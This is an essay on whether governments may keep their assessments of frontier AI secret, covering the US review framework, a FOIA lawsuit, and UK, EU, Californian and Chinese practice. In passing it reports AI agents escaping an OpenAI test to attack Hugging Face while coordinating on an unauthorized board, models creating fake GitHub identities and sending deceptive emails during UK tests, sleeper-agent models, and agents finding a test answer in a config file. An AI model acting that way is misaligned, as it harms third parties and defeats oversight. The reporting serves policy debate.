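The next day officials met representatives of large technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini (2026) reported that they went through the current draft of the framework and that the White House had no plans to publish it. Two days later Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement. The public and much of the industry still didn't know which models it covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were.

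A few details leaked. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that the framework exempted open-weight models for the time being, but that officials had told the companies they were considering including them. The administration had apparently replaced an earlier plan for a compulsory 90-day review with a voluntary 30-day one, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* (2026).

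### The lawsuit

On 7 August Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). It also asked for the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the names of the participants and the legal authority for both programmes. On 1 September it sued four agencies in federal court in Washington.

Protect Democracy asked for the procedures covering how a company takes part, who gets early access to a model, and why the government refuses access to others. It told the court that it did not want classified information, and it expressly excluded the benchmark and the thresholds from its request.

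It also asked the court to hurry. Developers release new models every few weeks or months, so the rules might have governed several releases before an ordinary FOIA case ended. Congress would also soon have to decide whether to renew legal protections for companies that share information about cyber threats. A senior official had said that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" without those protections, but Congress had not seen the programme's terms.

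The first release came in mid-September, when the White House science office sent 132 pages with nearly everything blanked out. Protect Democracy gave a copy to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that he had learned little beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of record. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement between the two sides that month.

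On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, writing for all four defendants, refused to release anything it had found. Protect Democracy posted the letter on its website, along with an index of the withheld records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes both. The index covers 30 records, 60 pages in all:

- A seven-page document dated 31 July and called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". For this one the government cited Exemptions 1, 3 and 5.
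- A draft executive order on AI security from 24 May, also seven pages long, which the government withheld under Exemption 5. The government offered this as the record showing the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE.
- Twenty-seven emails and one letter to AI companies, 46 pages in total, naming the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The government withheld them under Exemptions 1, 3 and 4.

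Exemption 1 covers classified information. Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects from disclosure, and the government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Exemption 4 covers confidential business information, and the government said the lists of partners came from AI companies' confidential customer lists. It cited Exemption 5 to protect presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice.

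The use of Exemption 1 for the framework is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The official may have been speaking loosely, or officials may have classified the document after receiving the request, which American rules allow under certain conditions. Another possible explanation is that the document mentions the classified thresholds, but then the government would normally have to release the other parts, and it told Protect Democracy that it could not reasonably separate any of them. The letter's phrase "grave damage to national security" matches neither the "serious" damage required for a Secret marking nor the "exceptionally grave" damage required for Top Secret, so it doesn't show how or when officials marked the document.

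The companies' meeting adds to the puzzle. If the framework was already classified on 4 August, everyone who saw it should have had a security clearance. If it wasn't, officials restricted it only after showing it to some of the largest companies in the industry. (They may also have shown the companies a shorter or earlier version.)

The earliest messages to AI companies about trusted partners listed in the index are dated 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework. Officials were therefore already approving who could use certain models while they were still writing the rules. The draft order offered as evidence of legal authority was written nine days before Trump signed the final one. The index lists no record of the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, although Protect Democracy had asked for them.

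Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions by early November. A judge could still order the government to release some or all of the pages.

### What officials and critics say

The administration has said little in public to defend the secrecy. On 1 October Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, warned against overregulating AI and called for closer work with industry to manage its risks and compete with China (Starks 2026, *National cyber director*). Those are reasons to make the review voluntary, but the government could still publish its rules.

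In September, The Next Web offered a better defence, which it noted the administration had not made publicly. Publishing the full criteria would show a hostile state what the government doesn't check, and that state could concentrate on the gaps. The article also gave the obvious reply, that officials could withhold the tests but publish who conducts the review and how long it takes, which would tell an attacker very little.

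On 9 September, 28 organizations, ranging from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Public Citizen, asked Trump to release the framework. In a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) helped to lead, they accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions. But they thought the government had a duty to disclose the standards, requirements and structure of the review, partly because it could use the review to deny the public access to a model.

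Their other main complaint was about competition. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the August preview. A large company that has read the rules can plan its next model and release schedule around them, while a smaller rival has to guess. The exemption for open-weight models weakens this complaint for now, since many small developers release their models that way. But those developers cannot know what they would have to do if officials ended the exemption.

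Secrecy about the government's review also hinders outside researchers. In July, AI agents that had escaped from an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the break-in on 26 August. The same day, two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis of about 1,300 records of the agents' activity. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. Outside experts are now working on ways to prevent a repeat, but they can't tell whether the government's review tests for this kind of failure or whether their remedies conflict with its requirements, as Protect Democracy has complained.

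Protect Democracy told the court in September that Congress had not seen the rules either. The 28 organizations pointed out that Congress was considering its own AI legislation and needed the framework to write it well. Josh Becker, a California state senator, filed a declaration supporting the lawsuit, according to the list of case documents in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026).

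### Britain's published tests

The British government publishes much more about the same kind of danger. On 1 December 2026 its testing body, the UK AI Security Institute, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is the institute's most difficult cyber range, a simulated computer network for practising attacks. The two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, even though the testers had not planted any weaknesses. The median cost of an attack by GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

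The institute also reported facts that make the result less alarming and help readers judge how far it applies to a real network. Nobody was defending the test network, OpenAI's safeguards were switched off, and the testers had accidentally given the models more initial access than intended. But an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded on the same range, and no model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April. The institute concluded that the evidence supported the "Critical" cyber rating for both models on OpenAI's own scale.

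The British findings assess the capabilities of American models in the field that Executive Order 14409 covers. An American hospital that wants to know what attackers might soon be able to do can read them, but it cannot read any results from the NSA's test.

British practice used to be more guarded. When the institute published results for five leading models in May 2024, it identified them only by colour, so outsiders could not tell which company's model had produced which results. The institute relies on companies' cooperation for early access and decides for itself what to publish. Its current openness is a policy that a later government could reverse.

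### California and the European Union

California and the European Union mostly require AI companies, rather than governments, to disclose risks, but their rules also determine how much officials learn that the public doesn't.

Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the uncut version for five years. They must also describe what kind of information they cut and why, as far as those same concerns allow. Readers therefore know that something is missing, which they would not know if its existence were also secret.

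Other information goes only to the state. Developers send California's emergency services office summaries of catastrophic risks from the models they use internally, every three months by default. These summaries matter because a company may run its most capable model for months before selling it. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. California exempts these reports from its public records law. Starting in 2027, the office will publish anonymized, combined information about incidents each year.

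The European rules require companies to disclose more to regulators than to the public. The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how to meet them. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter send the EU's AI Office their full safety framework and a detailed report on each model, including evaluation results and their reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. They must also report serious incidents quickly, within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

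Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They may leave out anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. European officials can therefore have a frank assessment of a model's dangers while its users see a short summary or nothing. The code itself is public, so small developers can read exactly what officials expect, which they can't do with the American framework.

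### China

China's published rules require companies that offer the public an AI service capable of influencing opinion to carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator publishes lists of registered services, but not their assessments.

The standard for these assessments is public. A technical document issued in 2024, which became the basis for a national standard in 2025, listed 31 risks and required companies to write at least 2,000 test questions covering them. At least 90 percent of a sample of the model's answers had to be acceptable. Most of the risks concern what a model might say, such as content that undermines state power, discriminates against a group or infringes someone's rights. The standard therefore shows companies a good deal about what the Chinese state wants to censor, but very little about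 whether a model could, for example, attack a power station.

Some Chinese work on catastrophic risks is public. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published the results of tests of Chinese and foreign models for dangers that included cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. It reported that no model had crossed its "red lines", the levels of risk it considered intolerable. Much more capable models have come out since.

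It isn't publicly known whether China's security agencies run secret tests like the NSA's. They have the same reasons to do so, and Chinese citizens have no practical way to make them say whether they do. For people in China, the joint British and American assessment may be the best official source on how well Kimi K3 can break into a network.

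## Whether a state may withhold its assessments of AI from citizens

When a government tests an AI model, it learns about a danger that its citizens already live with, and it needs a good reason not to tell them. To justify keeping an assessment secret, officials should be able to show that:

1. Publishing it would cause serious harm.
2. Secrecy would prevent that harm.
3. A partial or delayed release would not be safe enough.
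4. The harm is worse than what citizens lose by not knowing.

Officials can meet all four conditions for some details, such as an unpatched flaw in hospital software, but rarely for a whole assessment.

### What publication could damage

Officials may fear that publishing an assessment, such as a finding that a particular company's unreleased model has exceptional hacking skill, will show a rival which model to copy or steal. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) put the cost of training a leading model at close to $1 billion and noted that export controls restrict the necessary chips, so a rival may find theft easier. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and learned how its researchers designed models. Spies might also tamper with a model. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* describes experiments with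 "sleeper agent" models, which pass safety tests and misbehave later.

The argument for secrecy is much weaker once a model is on sale, because rivals can test it themselves and others publish results anyway. For example, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, reports that GPT-6 Astra had a 39 percent success rate on the company's hard challenges, up from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the hardest, "elite" challenges.

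Official testers can still learn things that a rival can't easily find out. The British institute tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards off, whereas the public version would often refuse a foreign agency's requests. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests of ways to bypass those safeguards, up from 59 percent for Sol. An official score may therefore reveal an ability that the safeguards usually hide, but it doesn't help anyone get past them.

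A commentary in Semafor argues that early knowledge of what AI models can do could be valuable for cyberattack and defence, and that a state would want to keep it private. This military interest is real, but it conflicts with warning the public. The NSA, which sets the threshold for the American review, also spies on foreign networks, so it can gain from weaknesses that nobody else has noticed.

Software flaws provide a better argument for withholding. If testers discover that a model can break into a widely used program, publishing the details could help attackers exploit the flaw before the program's maker fixes it. Security researchers commonly give the maker about 90 days before they publish. AI Frontiers suggests treating the period before a model's release as an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders use the model to find and repair flaws.

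A state can justify delaying the details of a flaw, but people can prepare without them. The day after Britain's institute published its Astra results, Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the National Cyber Security Centre had told organisations to reassess their resilience now. An official who fears alarming the public could likewise publish advice with the warning. Research on disasters gives little support to the idea that people would panic.

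Tests also stop working if developers know the questions. Truong, Wang and colleagues give an early example in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* GPT-4 solved all ten older programming problems but none of the ten recent ones, which suggested that it had memorized the answers. A company can also record any question that testers send to its model. CAISI, which tests AI for the American government, found that AI agents had discovered the solution to one hacking exercise in a configuration file, where someone had left it by accident.

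Truong and colleagues would keep a test's questions and answers private but publish what the test measures and the evidence that its scores are valid. They point to a face recognition test run by NIST. NIST keeps the test data secret, often even after the test is over, but publishes detailed reports on how well the products did. The government could handle tests of AI models in much the same way.

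Finally, companies may share more if officials promise confidentiality. *Position* (2025), a machine-learning paper, argues that outside evaluators need good access to a company's system and will get it only if each side can protect its private information. The Atomic Energy Commission's general manager had a similar worry about companies applying to build reactors. This is a fair argument for protecting a model's design, and it could even justify withholding an unflattering result for a few weeks if officials use the time to get the problem fixed.

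But companies give the British institute access even though it publishes many of its findings. The American government, which took two of Anthropic's models offline in June, has more bargaining power than the institute. The government could promise to protect trade secrets without promising to hide dangers.

### What citizens lose by not knowing

The same Semafor commentary acknowledges that governments don't use secret methods to approve medicines or secret tests to decide whether cars are safe. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) points out that car crash tests mainly protect the car's buyer, whereas an AI model can harm people who have never used it, even before anyone buys it. For example, a patient whose hospital loses its records in an AI-driven attack had no chance to choose a safer model.

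Semafor's writer doubts that the government is hiding much, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. That may be right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (June 2026) argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get a powerful model approved. But if officials don't know how to judge these models, citizens should know that. Otherwise they may assume that a model has passed a serious safety test when it has only been reviewed.

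Outside researchers can correct official mistakes only if they can see the work. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute complains that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance" of the American tests. Such scrutiny can cover how models behave during tests. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that two models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations during the British institute's tests in July, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails.

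The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards, but it didn't fully understand why they had turned to real targets. Publishing these embarrassing results let other testers avoid the same mistake, whereas an agency running a secret test could have withheld them.

Hidden rules also make favouritism easier. There is no public evidence that American officials have favoured a company improperly, but outsiders have no way to check. Protect Democracy points out that businesses can't tell whether their suppliers have early access to a powerful model, or what their competitors with access know. Even honest officials may come to see the problem as the largest developers do if they discuss the rules only with those companies. According to Nolan, some developers of open-weight models fear that customers will prefer closed models because closed models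 seem "government-approved".

Congress would need to see the programme's rules to supervise it on the public's behalf, as defenders of secrecy might suggest it do. Representative Lori Trahan has co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill to put a civilian-led body in charge of overseeing advanced AI. Members of Congress can't sensibly decide whether to replace the present system without knowing how it works, and voters need the same information to judge their representatives' decision.

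### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The nuclear record is a good guide to how officials behave. The White House has shared its AI framework much as the Atomic Energy Commission shared drafts of its reactor accident study. In both cases, the businesses that stood to gain from the technology knew more than the people exposed to its risks.

The distinction between how-to information and risk information also applies to AI. A working method for attacking a power station resembles the dimensions of a bomb's core, while a finding that a model can carry out such attacks is closer to a fallout warning. The mosaic argument may be stronger for AI. A former official writing in Lawfare warns that adversaries now use large language models to penetrate American secrets, so they may be able to piece together scattered clues faster than an amateur in a library could. Officials should therefore check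 a detailed test report more carefully before release than a single score, which gives an adversary much less to work with.

AI differs from nuclear weapons in who has the information. Most nuclear weapons knowledge began inside the government, and no law makes knowledge about AI "born secret," as one does for nuclear weapons. Companies build the models and sell them to the public, and private testers publish their own results. If the government tried to stop publication, it would face the same constitutional objections as in the *Progressive* case.

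If a state keeps its assessment of a released AI model secret, a rival with good engineers can still discover the model's abilities. Citizens, however, lose the opinion of an examiner that has no product to sell and is, at least in principle, accountable to them. They are left relying on the companies' own accounts, testers the companies have agreed to work with, and foreign governments.

AI also changes much faster than bombs. A bomb design from 1945 could still help a country that had never built one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes an advance in hacking ability that took only eight months, from April to December 2026. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) had warned in July that policymakers needed new tests to predict what models could do.

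A document can usually stay classified for up to ten years, fifteen times as long as those eight months. By the time such a secret expires, the assessment will probably be useless both to an enemy and to the hospital that needed it. Even ordinary delays are too long. The government took 84 days to refuse Protect Democracy's request for the framework, almost three times as long as the 30-day review the framework describes.

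AI differs from nuclear weapons in two other ways, one of which favors secrecy and the other disclosure. Someone who stole plans for the first atomic bomb still had to build enormous factories to use them, but a thief who copies a model's weights can run it on suitable chips almost immediately. Governments and companies therefore have even more reason to guard the weights than they had to guard bomb designs. But while a city could do little to protect itself from a hydrogen bomb, people can repair software, so a warning about an AI model's hacking ability may prevent the harm altogether.

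### Secret projects and unreleased models

Some of the most important assessments concern models that the public can't use and may not know about. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, April 2025), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after it first existed. By AGI (artificial general intelligence) he means a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He predicted that its builders would hide it for longer while using it to build still more powerful systems.

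Only a few dozen people might then be responsible for checking whether the system was trustworthy. Company leaders and a few officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo expected the White House to be involved but reluctant to consult many outsiders, since each of them could leak. If a worried employee spoke out, a president who already knew the secret might see them as a traitor rather than a useful witness. Kokotajlo feared that the insiders might trust a dangerous system or use an obedient one to seize power.

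Kokotajlo had once favoured secrecy himself, because he thought openness would start a race that someone would win by neglecting safety. He changed his mind when he concluded that rivals would race anyway and that China would find out what American companies were doing. He compared this with the Manhattan Project, which hid the bomb from Congress but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. (The War Department did tell a few congressional leaders in 1944.)

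This comparison shows that secrecy can fail against the enemy it is meant for. Publication may do harm even so, since the Soviet government still thought the Smyth Report worth translating and printing. Smaller countries and competing companies, which have fewer spies, might learn a good deal from an announcement. Kokotajlo accepts that some dangerous people would find things out sooner, but he thinks the risk is worth taking because many more researchers could look for faults, bringing perhaps ten to a thousand times as much brainpower. The figure is a guess, but the foreign analysts who worked out why Chernobyl exploded show that useful experts are often outside the group trusted with the secret.

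He now recommends a compromise. Companies would publish what their best internal models can do and why they think those models are safe. They would let at least ten thousand outside researchers test the models under close monitoring. They would keep the weights secret so that terrorists couldn't run the models themselves.

Other writers want companies to tell the government and stop there. America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar*, written by a think tank that supports the Trump administration, estimates that undisclosed models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. It warns that Executive Order 14409 covers only models that a company plans to release outside. Spies or employees could therefore get hold of a model more capable than anything the government uses to defend itself. The think tank proposes three remedies:

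- Officials could interpret the voluntary framework to include undisclosed models.
- The president could require companies to give agencies access to such models as soon as they surpass the company's previous best.
- Companies could report regularly, perhaps every month, on their best models' test scores and how much computing power they use.

Any of the think tank's three options would help officials, who can't warn people about a model they have never heard of. AI Frontiers also wants the government to know more about internal models while protecting those models from theft. But none of the three options would tell the public anything. If officials learn about a far more powerful model and keep quiet, the government is also hiding it from the public. In Kokotajlo's worst case, the White House is already among those who know.

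Internal models have already caused harm. METR warned in January 2025 that testing a model just before release was not enough. Eighteen months later, internal testing at OpenAI led to the Hugging Face break-in. Nolan reports that the American framework would restrict the use of a model by a company's own employees while the government reviews it. This would reduce the danger, but only for models that companies choose to submit, and for at most 30 days.

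### Seven cases

Officials should decide separately whether to withhold each piece of information in an assessment. The expiry dates in the table are suggestions, and a legislature could reasonably choose others.

| Information | Harm from release | Cost of withholding | Least secret alternative | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details of an unpatched flaw | Attackers use it before anyone fixes it | Owners of affected systems can't protect themselves | Tell the maker at once, and tell users how to limit the damage | 30 days after a fix is available; outside review after 90 days without one |
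| Test questions | Developers train models on them, and scores lose their meaning | Outsiders can't spot bad questions | Publish the test's design and some sample questions | When testers retire the test, except for questions that teach an attack |
| A model's score | Little if the model is on sale; otherwise it may attract thieves | Users and network owners misjudge the danger | Publish a range, with the test conditions | The day the model goes on sale |
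| The threshold for review | Developers tune models to score just below it | Nobody outside can check that officials treat companies equally | Publish the criteria and approximate level | Criteria: before the first review; exact figure: after six months |
| An official estimate that humans could lose control of a model | It may reveal secret sources or cause alarm | Citizens can't decide whether to accept the risk | Publish the conclusions, the uncertainty and any dissent | Conclusions: 30 days after officials finish it |
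| The existence of an unreleased, far stronger model | Rivals learn that it is possible and whom to rob | Nobody outside can prepare or object | Tell independent overseers at once, then announce its general abilities | Three months, whether or not anyone releases it |
| The legal authority and list of favoured partners | None for the authority; the list may expose partners to theft | Courts and excluded companies can't challenge decisions | Publish the law, the selection rules and the number of partners | Authority: the first day; names: when the model goes on sale, or after 90 days |

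Testers can sometimes use cryptography to publish more of a test. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed publishing the questions with a scrambled version of each correct answer, a string of characters that is easy to compute from the answer but very hard to reverse. Anyone who has an answer can scramble it the same way and see whether the strings match, while someone who doesn't know it learns almost nothing. The method suits questions with one exact answer, if that answer is too long or unusual to guess. It wouldn't work for judging whether a model can attack a whole network, since there may be many ways in.

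Keeping the exact threshold for review secret makes sense if companies would otherwise aim just below it. But Executive Order 14409 lets developers ask whether a model counts as covered. A company that asks about several models could narrow down the threshold from the answers, so secrecy is least effective against the companies with the most reason to exploit the threshold. The public could still use the general criteria. Mitchell reported that the framework applied to closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose a national security risk, but that officials hadn't clearly defined "state-of-the-art". Without a clear definition, the framework is hard to apply consistently, whether or not its criteria are secret.

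An official estimate of the chance that humans will lose control of an AI model would probably come from people used to working in secret. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that the head of the American intelligence agencies would lead a new AI task force, which would consult consumers, religious groups and others as well as AI companies. These groups could hardly give useful advice if officials withheld their estimate of the danger.

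Such an estimate would be very uncertain, and newspapers might quote only its worst figure, as the Atomic Energy Commission feared they would with its accident study. But officials can publish a range and explain why experts disagree. Intelligence agencies can do this without naming their sources, as American agencies did in 2007 when they published the main judgements of a secret report on Iran's nuclear programme. Publishing the probability of a disaster would not show an enemy how to cause one, and citizens need that estimate more than almost anything else in the table.

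Whether a state may hide the existence of a far stronger model is a harder question. A government with a model that could disable an enemy's air defences might reasonably hide that ability for longer than three months, because the enemy could repair the weakness. It could still say that it had a model well beyond anything on sale, and name the independent body responsible for checking it. The secret would then be shallow, so legislators could ask about it and voters could object to it.

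By contrast, the government has no good reason to hide the law it relies on. Just Security points out that Executive Order 14409 cites no statute that would authorize a compulsory permit system, and argues that the administration couldn't lawfully have created one without a statute. Officials may keep their lawyers' frank advice private and still name the law. Naming it tells an enemy nothing useful, and a company or citizen needs to know which law it is to challenge the programme in court.

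The list of partners deserves some temporary protection because those companies hold powerful hacking tools before most defenders do. That reason no longer applies once the model is on general sale. Commercial confidentiality needn't prevent publication either, since partners could agree to be named as a condition of early access.

Expiry dates on secrecy help only if officials must release the information when the date arrives. If officials can extend the secrecy themselves, they will be tempted to do so whenever the information is embarrassing. Someone outside the agency should have to read the document and approve each extension, which should last for a fixed period and be announced publicly.
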